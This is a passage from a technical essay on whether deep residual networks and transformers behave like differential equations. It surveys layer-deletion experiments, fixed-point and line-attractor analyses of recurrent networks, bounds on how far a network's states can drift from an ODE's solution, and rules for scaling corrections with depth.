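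Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks build representations and later blocks refine them. In a network whose state kept the same size throughout, the first few blocks changed the state a great deal, the first by up to twice the state's length. Deleting these early blocks severely harmed the network's performance, while deleting most later blocks had little effect.

They also checked whether the later blocks are interchangeable, as steps of one repeated procedure would be. Applying the last block 20 extra times made the activations explode until they scaled its output down. With scaling, accuracy on the roughly 51 test images closest to the decision boundary rose from 43% to 53%, a gain of about five images, but the test loss increased. Training with shared weights in all but the first few blocks of each stage also worked badly until each block got its own normalisation settings.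 The later blocks are similar enough for sharing to work with that change, but the error was still higher, at 6.62% compared with 6.13% for the ordinary 110-layer network, which has three times the parameters.

Iterative estimation overlaps with the ODE view. Taking small steps against a gradient g(x) is Euler's method for the equation dx/dt = −g(x), so a network that refined its estimates this way would follow an ODE with an unusually clear meaning. A trained network cannot follow that equation exactly, because g depends on the correct label and the network receives only the input. Refinement also doesn't have to be smooth, since one block can overshoot and the next can correct it.

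### A sum of separate contributions

Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer's residual stream as a communication channel. Each sublayer reads from the stream through one set of weights and writes to it through another. What it writes stays there until another sublayer removes it, so a layer can use information from a much earlier one. Multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights gives "virtual weights", which describe how much of the earlier layer's output the later layer reads. An attention head typically works in only 64 or 128 of the stream's dimensions, so two heads can use the same stream without affecting each other.

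The method works best in very small models. In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs, the score for each possible next token is the sum of a direct term and one term for each attention head. The direct term depends only on the current token and can capture pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Each head's term links an earlier token to the current one and raises or lowers the scores of possible next tokens. Unlike the paths of Veit and colleagues, these terms add up exactly, because the model is linear once the attention pattern is fixed.

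This leads to an objection to studying trajectories at all. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the MLPs so far have about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of them have written to the same vector. Elhage and colleagues expect such vectors to be unusually hard to interpret, so they study connections between layers instead. A trajectory follows only the running total, which is hard to explain without the individual contributions, just as a month of changes in a bank balance is hard to explain without the list of payments.

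Listing the individual contributions is much harder for a large model. Elhage and colleagues analysed models with at most two layers and had far less success with MLPs, whose nonlinearity prevents an exact split into paths. Their account also does not rule out an ODE. An ODE's state is its starting point plus everything added along the way, so we could divide that sum into contributions too. The disagreement is about whether the total or its parts better explain the network.

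### Tests on language models

The early deletion experiments used image classifiers, but later work repeated them on transformers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the first layer was crucial, but deleting any other single layer barely affected how well the model predicted text. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer and swapped each pair of adjacent layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Some changes at the ends of the network were catastrophic, but elsewhere the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. Models with more layers were more robust.

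Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the layers' operations can happen in either order. However, small corrections from each layer are enough to produce the same pattern. If two layers add a(x) and b(x), deleting the second removes all of b(x). Swapping them changes the result by roughly b′(x)a(x) − a′(x)b(x), where primes denote Jacobians, and each term is a product of two small quantities. If the corrections are about 1% of the state and the Jacobians are about 0.01 in size, a deletion changes the state by about 1% and a swap by at most about 0.02%.

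Robustness also depends on the task. In *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024), models that had lost or gained a layer could still answer multiple-choice questions but scored zero on school mathematics problems and programming tasks. Reasoning may need particular layers in a particular order, but longer answers also give small errors more chances to spoil the result. If each token has a 95% chance of being unaffected by the change, a 100-token answer has less than a 1% chance of being entirely unaffected.

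Lad and colleagues propose that different accounts of what layers do fit different depths. The first layers combine pieces of words into whole words and names, and the next layers build features step by step. From about the middle of the network, groups of neurons jointly promote likely next tokens, much like an ensemble, and the last layers remove features that are no longer useful. The boundaries between these stages are fuzzy, and the evidence comes from averages over many tokens.

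Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, also found a change halfway through the network, in Llama 3.1 70B. On school mathematics problems, corrections in the first half mostly pointed against the current state, which suggests that they were erasing features. Around the middle, corrections became smaller relative to the state and began to reinforce it. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what later layers added, although it affected the output as much as skipping an earlier layer. So the late layers work largely independently of each other, as ensemble averaging implies. An ODE whose field hardly depends on the state could also describe this. Some layers built directly on others far away, which fits Elhage and colleagues' picture.

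The result most favourable to the ODE view comes from two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the deeper model's states from the shallower model's, and the best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. We would expect this if depth is time, but the test is weak, because any two models that move gradually from representing the current word to predicting the next one would match in roughly this way, even if their states followed jagged paths.

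Csordás and colleagues compared mathematics problems of different difficulty, and questions that require different numbers of facts in sequence. In both cases, about the same layers mattered, and the network did not use more of its depth for harder problems. But small transformers that they trained from scratch on mathematics did use later layers for later steps, so this pattern is not a fixed property of the architecture.

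### What each account predicts

The table lists each mechanism's predictions for a network with N layers. The predictions for the ODE view are based on corrections of size 1/N that vary smoothly with depth.

| | ODE view | Ensemble averaging | Iterative estimation | Sum of separate contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a layer | Small change, of order 1/N | Small change; errors grow gradually with more deletions | Small change, except for the layer that makes the first estimate | Depends on what the layer writes and which layers read it |
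| Swapping neighbours | Tiny change, of order 1/N³ | Small change, of order 1/N² if corrections are of size 1/N | Small change if both layers refine the same features | Small change unless one layer reads what the other writes |
| Angle between successive updates | Small, and shrinks as N grows | Stays about the same as N grows | Small for gradual refinement, above 90° if layers overshoot | Near 90° if layers write to separate dimensions |
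| Doubling the depth | Same path in smaller steps | More corrections to average, so a lower loss | Finer or further refinement, with diminishing returns | No general prediction |

Deletion experiments cannot distinguish between the first three accounts, because all three predict that most layers are dispensable. The fourth also allows for this, if most layers write little that other layers need for the task. A single swap is not much more informative, because the ODE view and ensemble averaging differ in how fast the effect of a swap shrinks as networks get deeper.

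A lower loss in deeper networks fits every account. Chang and colleagues doubled the depth of networks by copying trained blocks and then training further. Their results also fit both the ODE view and iterative estimation, because a copied block can take a smaller step or refine the same estimate again.

The angle between successive updates distinguishes the ODE view from ensemble averaging more clearly. Suppose each update consists of a shared part and an independent error of the same size, at right angles to it. The angle between two such updates is about 60°, however many layers the network has. Csordás and colleagues measured the angle between each update and the current state. This doesn't settle which view is right, because two updates can make the same angle with the state and still point in different directions.

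Measuring only the states' positions can miss this difference. If each layer's independent error is of size 1/N, the errors mostly cancel and their total is of order 1/√N. The states of a deep ensemble can therefore stay close to a smooth curve, and even to the solution of an ODE, while the individual updates zigzag around it.

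## What a dynamical explanation has to deliver

An ODE can follow a network's hidden states closely and still leave us unable to say why the network gave a particular answer. Whether that is a failure depends on what we want from an explanation. Four tests, in roughly increasing order of difficulty, separate the things people may mean when they say that a dynamical model explains a network:

1. Description: a few variables capture most of what the hidden states do.
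2. Prediction: the model gives the right states or outputs for inputs that played no part in fitting it.
3. Intervention: the model implies that a certain change to the states or weights will alter the behaviour in a certain way, and it does.
4. Computation: the model says what the network works out from its input, in terms a person can follow.

Tide tables pass the prediction test but not the intervention test. A harbour master can fit a sum of regular waves to past water levels and predict next year's high tides, but can't use the fitted waves to predict how a new breakwater would change the water levels.

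Interventions can also be too easy a test. Deleting half of a network's layers will almost certainly change its answers, and predicting that requires no theory. The dynamical model has to predict a specific effect that a random change of the same size does not have. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) defines understanding a model roughly as being able to predict how changes to its input or to the model itself would affect its output in a wide range of cases. This definition covers prediction and intervention but not computation.

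*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) sets a more practical standard, whose highest level is solving a problem. One of Farid's cases is a language model that gets stuck repeating a phrase. Farid treats the loop as a well that the text can escape through random sampling, and finds that the escape rate depends on the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) as the physics of such wells predicts. Three controllers based on this analysis removed exact loops from GPT-2's text, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. A correct explanation need not lead to a fix, so the intervention test requires only that the intervention have the predicted effect.

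### Do equations of motion explain anything by themselves?

Philosophers of cognitive science have argued about this since the 1990s. Tonneau recounts that in 1995 Tim van Gelder used the Watt governor to suggest that cognition resembles a dynamical system without representations more than a digital computer. The governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weights on hinged arms spin with the engine, and when the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the steam valve. Coupled equations for the arm angle and the engine speed explain this behaviour without any step in which the device stores a number and calculates a correction.

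*After the Philosophy of Mind* (Chemero and Silberstein, 2008) presents the debate as a choice between mechanistic and dynamical explanation. A mechanistic explanation divides a system into parts, says what each part does, and shows how their organisation produces the behaviour. A dynamical explanation, on Chemero and Silberstein's view, shows that the behaviour follows from a general law and the starting conditions, much as an eclipse follows from the laws of motion and the positions of the sun, earth and moon. *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation* (Zednik, 2011) calls this the received view and challenges it, because some dynamical models also describe mechanisms.

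Kaplan and Craver reject it outright. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011) they argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly correspond to elements of the mechanism. One of their test cases is the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model of finger movements. People can wag their two index fingers in alternation at low speed, but as they speed up they switch to moving them together. If φ is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle, the model is

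dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

Alternation (φ = 180°) is stable only while b/a is above 1/4, and the ratio falls as the fingers speed up, so the equation accounts neatly for the switch out of alternation. But φ describes the fingers, and neither a nor b stands for anything in the nervous system. By Kaplan and Craver's criterion, the equation therefore describes the switch without explaining it.

Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, replies that some models explain without fitting the mechanist framework. These minimal models explain why systems with different parts behave alike by showing that the differences do not matter. This seems right for questions about a whole class of systems, but it helps less in explaining why a particular network made a particular mistake.

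The governor is an awkward example for van Gelder's side, because the variables in its equations are the angle of a real arm and the speed of a real engine, so the explanation would satisfy Kaplan and Craver too.

We know every part of an artificial network, so its exact update rule trivially meets Kaplan and Craver's demand, since every variable is the activity of a unit and every coefficient is a weight. But nobody can understand that rule, so the dispute here is about reduced models with a few variables. Someone who accepts explanation by general laws could be satisfied with a reduced equation that correctly predicts the hidden states for new inputs and new starting points. Kaplan and Craver would also want each variable to correspond to something the network uses, such as a direction in the hidden state that a later layer reads. The intervention test checks this by moving the state along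 that direction and seeing whether the output changes as the model implies.

Van Gelder might reject the computation test, since the governor works without computing anything. That is harder to accept for a classifier, because each input has a correct answer and we usually want to know which features of the input led to the classifier's answer.

### Finding slow points in a recurrent network

Dynamical interpretation has worked best on recurrent networks. These read a sequence one item at a time and update their state with the same function at every step:

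xₜ = F(xₜ₋₁, uₜ),

where uₜ is the current input, for example a word. Time here is literal, and with the input fixed at zero the network applies one map F(x) again and again.

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, look for states where the network hardly moves. For a network with discrete steps, their method minimises

q(x) = ½‖F(x) − x‖²,

which is half the squared distance the state covers in one step. They start the search from many states that the network visits during its task. Where q is zero, the state is a fixed point. Where q is small but not zero, it is a slow point, which may look the same as a fixed point for as long as the task lasts. Trained networks can be expected to have mostly approximate fixed points, as *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) notes, because a true fixed point holds a state forever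 and training only covers a finite time.

The next step is to approximate the network near each of these points with a linear system, using the Jacobian of F. Small displacements shrink along directions where the Jacobian's eigenvalue λ has magnitude below 1, and grow where the magnitude is above 1. If the magnitude is close to 1, the network retains the displacement for a number of steps given by the time constant τ = 1/|ln|λ||. With λ = 0.9, τ is about 9.5 steps, and with λ = 0.999 it is about 1,000. Complex eigenvalues produce rotation.

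Sussillo and Barak illustrate the method with a two-variable ODE:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

In continuous time, displacements shrink if the real part of the eigenvalue is negative and grow if it is positive. At the fixed points (1, ½) and (−1, −½) both eigenvalues are −1, so both points attract. At the origin the eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37, so states approach it along one direction and move away along another, which makes it a saddle. States that start near the origin end up at one attractor or the other, depending on which side they start on, so a system like this can implement a decision and store the result.

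Sussillo and Barak found the same arrangement in a trained network of 1,000 units that had to remember three bits, each of which an input pulse could set to +1 or −1. They located 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each possible memory. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use, and the rest were saddles with a single unstable direction. To find out whether the network used the saddles, they gradually strengthened a pulse that flips one bit. The state passed closer and closer to a saddle until it crossed to the other memory. The intervention had a specific predicted effect, and the analysis also shows what each attractor represents.

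A second network, with 200 units, produced sine waves at 51 different frequencies. Its states circled far from any fixed point, yet the eigenvalues at the fixed point in the middle of each circle gave the right frequency. Sussillo and Barak caution that all their tasks were deliberately simple.

### A line attractor in sentiment classifiers

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a more practical task, classifying reviews as positive or negative. Its main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in its state. The activity of individual units looked inscrutable, but two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the network's states across 1,000 test reviews. Before training,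 the states were spread over many more directions.

With the input set to zero, they found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve. States near the curve moved quickly onto it and then hardly moved along it, which defines a line attractor. The curve also ran in the direction that the readout measures, so a state's position on it was in effect the network's current prediction.

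A mode is the pattern of activity that belongs to one eigenvalue. The slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of around 100 words. Over an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, the slowest mode keeps about 84% of its value, while the next two keep only about 17%. Most other modes fade much faster.

To see what the network stores in the slowest mode, Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated the lasting effect of a single word u:

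effect on the final state ≈ λᵏ · r · (ℓ·Bu)

Here B is the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the input, and k is the number of words still to come. The left eigenvector ℓ determines how much of a word's effect enters the slowest mode, and the right eigenvector r gives the direction in which that effect persists. The product ℓ·Bu is a single number for each word, and it had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was near zero for neutral ones. Because λ is close to 1 and r points along the curve, each word moves the state along the curve by this number wherever it comes in the review, which means the network mostly counts positive and negative words.

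Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same mechanism in four architectures and three datasets, although one simple network without gates also had an unstable oscillation. Ross's minimal models explain this kind of agreement between networks with such different internal parts. The mechanism also largely meets Kaplan and Craver's demand, provided that directions in the state can count as parts, because words move the state along the line and the readout depends on its position there.

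The prediction test went less well. The linear approximation was off by about 10% after a single step, and the errors accumulated over a review, so the linearised network classified much worse than the original. Counting also ignores word order, so it cannot handle "not bad". On Yelp the LSTM reached 95.05% accuracy, compared with 93.37% for a classifier that only adds up word scores, so the line attractor could not account for all of the LSTM's accuracy.

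Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found much of the rest in a GRU, a similar gated network. Words such as "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line, and it takes about five to ten words to return. Until it does, the network responds differently to new words. After "not", for example, positive words count for less or even against the review. Two directions captured 96.2% of the variance in these excursions. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed those two directions from the state at every step, the network stopped handling context but kept counting.

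The initial state was also off the line, which gave extra weight to the first words of a review. Removing the two directions only from the initial state lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, while removing two random directions had no effect. The drop is small, but the random control makes it stronger evidence than a larger drop without a control.

Finally, they built a readable model that adds up word scores and lets modifiers change the scores of the words that follow, with an effect that fades. It reached 95.63% accuracy on Yelp, compared with 93.57% for plain word scores and 95.84% for the GRU, so it recovered about 90% of the difference. This nearly passes the computation test. However, they trained the readable model on the reviews' labels rather than the GRU's answers, so its accuracy shows only that such rules are nearly enough for the task. The evidence that the GRU follows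 them comes mainly from the interventions.

A compact description of a network's dynamics can still suggest the wrong mechanism. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, re-examined a well-known line attractor in a 100-unit network that receives two signals and reports the sign of whichever one a cue selects. They fitted a polynomial equation in one variable that reproduced the network's trajectories with an error of about 3%. While a signal is on, the network has two stable fixed points, one for each choice, with an unstable one between them. The signal moves the unstable point so that the current state is on the correct side of it. For one weak signal, the input directly pushed the state towards the wrong choice, but the network still chose correctly. An account in which the input simply pushes the state along a line would predict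 the wrong choice in this case.

Marraffa and colleagues also object that researchers choose the threshold for a slow point subjectively, and that linear approximations are valid near fixed points but not near slow ones. Sussillo and Barak had anticipated part of this by keeping the small leftover drift as a constant and using the approximation only where the linear term is larger than both the drift and the curvature. The usual theoretical support for linearising is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites. It guarantees that a system near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linearisation, but only if no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. An ideal line attractor has such an eigenvalue in the direction that matters most, so the theorem doesn't cover the case these explanations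 rely on. That makes direct tests on the network more important.

### What residual networks lack

Recurrent networks suit this analysis because they use the same weights at every step. If F leaves a state unchanged once, it will do so every time. In a residual network whose blocks have different weights, a state that block 8 leaves unchanged is a fixed point of block 8 only, and block 9 may move it a long way. Lagzi could run a digit classifier for 1,000 layers to see where it settled because all its layers had the same weights. The layers of an ordinary transformer have different weights, so there is no obvious way to extend one from 96 layers to 1,000.

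It would help if the field changed slowly with depth, because a fixed point could then drift gradually from layer to layer while the states followed it. But the states have to approach the point faster than it moves. If each block shrinks the distance between a state and the point by 10%, that distance takes about ten layers to fall to a third, so the field would have to stay nearly the same for at least that many layers.

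Transformers may not have enough layers for concepts that describe long-run behaviour, such as attractors and Lyapunov exponents. Farid puts the usual range at 6 to about 100 layers and concludes that these concepts need finite-time versions. If each layer shrinks the difference between two states by 10%, 3% of the difference remains after 32 layers, but 53% remains after six. Calling the six-layer case an attractor would be misleading, since more than half of the original difference reaches the output.

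Lyapunov exponents run into the same limit. They measure the average rate at which small differences grow or shrink:

λᵢ = (1/T) · Σₜ log rᵢ(t), as T goes to infinity,

where rᵢ(t) is the factor by which step t stretches the i-th direction. In the recurrent network that Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, use as an example, the estimates had settled after about 100 steps, which is as many layers as the deepest of Farid's transformers have. The theory they rely on also assumes that whatever drives the network from outside keeps the same statistics over time. In a residual network, the changing weights play that role, and the early, middle and late layers of language models do visibly different things. Even a much deeper transformer might therefore have no long-run average to converge to. A finite-time exponent avoids the problem by averaging only over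 the layers that exist, but its value can depend on the input and on which layers we include.

Part of the sentiment analysis carries over. For a given input, the singular vectors of the product of the layers' Jacobians play a similar role to the left and right eigenvectors, because they pair each direction at the starting layer with the direction of its effect at a later layer. But in the recurrent network, a single analysis for each fixed point applied at every step. In a residual network the product is different for each input and each pair of layers, so we would have to show separately that the directions mean the same thing across inputs and layers.

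The sentiment classifiers also had an easier task because the answer depends on a single running score. For recurrent networks that sort text into N categories, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes attractors that form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a line for two categories and a triangle for three. A language model that chooses among 100,000 possible next tokens would need 99,999 dimensions to do the same, more than its residual stream has, so it must choose its next token in some other way. A few dimensions may be enough for a narrower question, such as whether a review is positive, and a result like the line attractor is more plausible there.

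## When a deep residual network converges to a differential equation

Results about an ODE's stability or attractors carry over to a residual network only if the network's states stay near the ODE's solution. Sander and colleagues proved a limit on how far apart the two can be. They divide each correction by the number of layers N, so the network follows

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + (1/N) · f(xₙ, θₙ),

and they compare it with an ODE whose vector field v equals f(·, θₙ) at time n/N and varies smoothly in between. At every layer,

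‖xₙ − x(n/N)‖ ≤ (e^L − 1) · C_N / (2NL).

The left side is the distance between the network's state after n layers and the ODE's solution at the matching time. L is the field's Lipschitz constant, the limit on how fast it varies from one state to another. C_N is the largest acceleration that the ODE can give the state:

C_N = max ‖∂v/∂t + (∂v/∂x)v‖

Acceleration matters because Euler's method moves in a straight line during each step. A step of length 1/N therefore has an error of at most C_N/(2N²), and N such errors add up to at most C_N/(2N). The factor (e^L − 1)/L accounts for later layers magnifying the errors of earlier ones.

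For dx/dt = −x, starting from 1, both L and C_N are 1, so the bound is 0.86/N. With ten steps, the bound is 0.086 and the actual error is 0.019. The bound weakens quickly as L grows. With L = 10, it is about 1,100 · C_N/N, which is useless for a network of 100 layers. The true gap may still be far smaller.

The acceleration has two sources. The term (∂v/∂x)v comes from the state moving through the field, and ∂v/∂t comes from the field itself changing with time. If we fill the gaps between layers by interpolating the corrections, then between layers n and n + 1

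∂v/∂t = N · (f(x, θₙ₊₁) − f(x, θₙ)),

because the field has only 1/N of a time unit in which to change. If f differs between neighbouring layers by an amount of order 1/N, C_N stays bounded and the gap shrinks like 1/N. If it differs by a fixed amount, C_N grows in proportion to N and cancels the N in the denominator, so the bound no longer shrinks with depth.

This problem occurs in Sander and colleagues' example, where f = θ² and the interpolated weights alternate between 1 and −1. The gap between the network and the ODE stays at 2/3. The weights change by 2 in each time step of 1/N, so C_N is 4N and the bound is 2 at every depth. If the weights instead move from 1 to −1 once over the whole depth, C_N is 4 for any N, and both the network and the ODE end close to 1/3.

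### Small corrections without similar layers

The bound assumes an ODE whose field varies smoothly in time. *Universal interpolation for deep residual self-attention networks* (Marcotte and Bruna, 2026) instead holds each layer's weights constant during its time step and lets the field jump between steps. ∂v/∂t is then zero within each step, so the acceleration is at most L·F, where F is the largest size of f. The same argument gives a gap of at most (e^L − 1)F/(2N), which shrinks with depth however different the layers are.

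Every sufficiently deep residual network with corrections of size 1/N is close to some ODE, as long as f and its Lipschitz constant stay bounded. These conditions guarantee that trajectories do not cross, but the ODE may be no simpler than the network, because its vector field can have as many unrelated pieces as the network has blocks. The ODE view also requires the field to change gradually from block to block, which is a stronger condition.

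It is easy to mistake evidence of small corrections for evidence of this stronger property. Sander and colleagues tried running residual networks backwards, as one can do with an ODE:

x̃ₙ = x̃ₙ₊₁ − (1/N) · f(x̃ₙ₊₁, θₙ)

Training normally requires storing every hidden state, which takes about 22 GiB for a 152-layer network and batches of 128 images, compared with 220 MiB for the weights. If the states can be recomputed from the last one, training can save memory by not storing them.

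The backward step is slightly wrong because it evaluates f at xₙ₊₁, while the forward step evaluated it at xₙ. These points are at most F/N apart, so the two corrections differ by at most LF/N², and the error over N layers is of order 1/N. Both steps use the same weights θₙ, so this bound does not depend on how much the weights change from one layer to the next. Sander and colleagues point out that recovering the states therefore requires small corrections but does not require the weights to vary smoothly with depth.

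In their experiments, the method failed on a 101-layer network trained on ImageNet, even though they used it only in the third stage, which has 23 blocks. On CIFAR-10 they trained a simpler network that shrinks the image at the start and then keeps the state the same size. The approximate gradients led to a large test error with few layers but worked as well as exact gradients with many. This success shows that the corrections were small enough, but it could just as well happen in a network whose neighbouring layers did unrelated things.

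Heun's method gives a more informative comparison, because the error in running a network built on it backwards does depend on smoothness. The method averages the field at the start of a step with the field at a provisional end point, using the next layer's weights for the second. The error falls to order 1/N² if the weights of neighbouring layers are close enough. With approximate gradients, these networks trained better than ordinary ones at most depths and about as well at 2, 32 and 64 layers. This suggests that the weights were fairly smooth, at least in the networks built on Heun's method.

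Sander and colleagues also checked whether dividing the corrections by N lowers accuracy. A 101-layer network reached 95.5% on CIFAR-10 with or without the 1/N factor. On ImageNet, it reached 77.9% with the factor and 77.8% without. But training can enlarge the weights to make up for the factor, so we can't infer the size of the corrections from equal accuracy.

Sander and colleagues' best evidence that a residual network can be close to a differential equation comes from networks with tied weights within each stage. They trained a network with four blocks per stage on CIFAR-10 and one with eight on ImageNet, then used the same weights in deeper networks with correspondingly smaller steps. The deeper networks had up to 64 blocks in one stage on CIFAR-10 and 100 in every stage on ImageNet. Without retraining, accuracy stayed above 94.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 95.25% at the original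 depth, and above 72% on ImageNet, compared with 73.1%. Taking more and smaller steps along the same field therefore gave nearly the same results. Chang and colleagues' depth-doubling experiments did not include this check. After untying the weights and training further, Sander and colleagues reached 95.65% on CIFAR-10 and 75.1% on ImageNet.

### Whether training keeps neighbouring layers similar

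In networks with separate weights for each block, the weights must still vary smoothly with depth after training, and there is reason to expect that they can. A block's gradient depends on its input state and on the gradient from later layers. With corrections of size 1/N, both are nearly the same for neighbouring blocks, so blocks that start with similar weights receive similar updates and stay similar.

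Sander and colleagues turned this into a theorem for linear corrections, f(x, θ) = θx. The whole network then multiplies its input by a product of matrices (I + θₙ/N), and training fits this product to a target matrix. They assume that

- the starting weights have norm at most 1/4;
- neighbouring weights start within a distance of order 1/N of each other, and approach a function of depth as N grows;
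- the starting loss satisfies √loss < m/(4√(2Me³)), where M and m are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix.

The weights of neighbouring layers then stay within order 1/N of each other throughout training under gradient flow, which is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. As N grows, the weights approach a function ψ(s, t) of depth s and training time t, and the network approaches the ODE dx/ds = ψ(s, t)x, with errors of order 1/N.

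The assumption about the loss is restrictive. If we scale the data so that every eigenvalue is 1, the starting loss has to be below about 0.0016, so the network must begin very close to the right answer. Also, a linear network can only compute linear functions, which don't require depth.

Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks towards Neural ODEs*, removed both restrictions for a finite training time. Each block in their main model has two weight matrices, V and W, with a nonlinearity σ between them:

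f(x) = V σ(Wx), up to factors that depend on the width

All blocks start with the same random W and with V = 0, so the network begins as the identity map, which corresponds to the ODE dx/dt = 0. If σ is smooth and bounded, and training limits the size of each gradient, the weights of neighbouring blocks provably differ by at most K/N at any training time up to T. As N grows, the trained network converges to an ODE with a nonlinear field. The constant K in the proof grows exponentially with T, though in an experiment on synthetic data the differences grew much more slowly.

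For training that continues indefinitely, the theorem also requires that the hidden width exceed a constant times the number of training examples, that the network be deep enough, and that the target outputs be small. Gradient flow then drives the training loss to zero, and the limiting ODE fits every training example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so unless the constant is small, a network trained on it would have to be far wider than the ones people use.

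They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with corrections scaled by 1/N, and compared starting all layers with the same weights against the usual method of drawing each layer's weights independently at random. GELU is a smooth version of ReLU.

| Nonlinearity | Starting weights | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Smooth in depth after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Tied | 80.5% | 79.9% | Yes |
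| GELU | Independent | 89.8% | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU | Tied | 97.4% | 88.1% | No |
| ReLU | Independent | 98.4% | 88.4% | No |

Of the four networks, only one met the theorem's main conditions, which are a smooth nonlinearity and identical initial weights in every layer. It was the only one whose weights stayed smooth across depth, and it was also the least accurate. We can't attribute the whole difference in accuracy to smoothness, since identical initial weights also make all the layers begin with the same features. With ReLU, the weights became jagged even when they started out identical across layers, and Marion and colleagues proved that this happens in a simple setting. In the experiments, they judged smoothness by eye from plots of individual weights against depth.

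Thorpe and van Gennip (2023), in *Deep limits of residual neural networks*, studied the best possible weights, regardless of how training finds them. Using Γ-convergence, a form of convergence designed for minimisation problems, they proved that the best weights for the N-layer problem approach the best weights for the ODE problem as N grows, up to a subsequence. Taking a subsequence allows for the best weights switching between several equally good solutions as depth increases. Convergence of the best weights does not follow merely from every fixed choice of weights giving a network that converges to an ODE.

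The smoothness comes from a penalty in the loss on weights that vary too much between layers, similar to the one Haber and Ruthotto proposed. The theorem therefore shows that smooth solutions have a sensible limit, but it gives no reason to expect smooth solutions without the penalty. Thorpe and van Gennip also don't address the difficulty of finding the best weights.

### Random starting weights and the size of the corrections

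People normally draw each layer's starting weights independently, so the weights don't vary smoothly from layer to layer at all. N corrections of equal size move the state N times as far as one correction if they all point the same way, but typically only √N times as far if their directions are independent, because most of the movement cancels. The table shows this for 100 layers.

| Factor on each push of size 1 | Total if pushes are aligned | Typical total if pushes are independent |
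|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| 1/√N = 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1/N = 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |

To keep the total at about 1 as depth grows, aligned pushes must be scaled by 1/N and independent ones by 1/√N. Marion, Fermanian and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime*, made this precise for networks before training. With independent weights and a factor of 1/N^β, the state explodes as depth grows if β is below 1/2, and the network approaches the identity map if β is above 1/2. Only β = 1/2 gives a finite limit other than the identity. If the weights vary smoothly with depth, the dividing value is β = 1. In experiments with weights of intermediate smoothness, it was between 1/2 and 1.

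At β = 1/2 the limit is a stochastic differential equation (SDE), in which random noise drives the state. For blocks of the form Vσ(x) with normally distributed weights of variance 2/d, where d is the dimension of the state, it is

dx = √(2/d) · dB · σ(x).

B is a matrix of independent Brownian motions, which are continuous random paths whose movements over separate intervals are independent. On average, the gap between the network and the SDE is of order 1/√N, which shrinks more slowly than the gap to an ODE.

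The noise in this SDE comes from the weights, so it is fixed once they are drawn. Every input is then subject to the same noise, and the same input always follows the same path. But the path has no velocity, because over a short time h it moves a distance of order √h, so its average speed is of order 1/√h and grows without limit as h shrinks. Tools that need a direction of motion at each state, such as the search for fixed points of a vector field, therefore don't carry over directly.

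These results describe the start of training. Marion and colleagues trained such networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, choosing the best learning rate for each. The networks failed to learn if the starting corrections were much too large. If the corrections were so small that the network began as nearly the identity map, accuracy was about as good as at the dividing value, with perhaps a slight loss on CIFAR-10. The smoothness of the trained weights depended strongly on how they were initialized.

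Standard transformers use no such factor. They normalise the input to each sublayer instead, so before training each sublayer adds a roughly independent vector of about the same size to the residual stream. After n additions the stream is about √n times as large as one of them, so the hundredth addition is about 10% as large as the stream. An untrained transformer is therefore closer to the 1/√N case than to the 1/N case.

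### Which scaling trains best

For several years the best-supported advice was to scale each correction by 1/√N, which would have made the ODE a poor model of well-designed deep networks. In *Tensor Programs VI*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared ways of scaling the corrections and the learning rate as depth grows. They wanted the best settings for a shallow network to remain the best for a deep one, so that the settings could be tuned on the shallow network using less compute. For blocks with a single weight matrix, they identified one optimal rule, Depth-μP, which multiplies each correction by 1/√N.

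Under this rule, the random starting weights in each block contribute about 1/√N, and because these contributions are independent, their sum is of order 1. The learned change in each block contributes only about 1/N, but these changes point in similar directions, so their sum is also of order 1. A trained network then resembles an SDE whose drift comes from training and whose noise comes from the starting weights.

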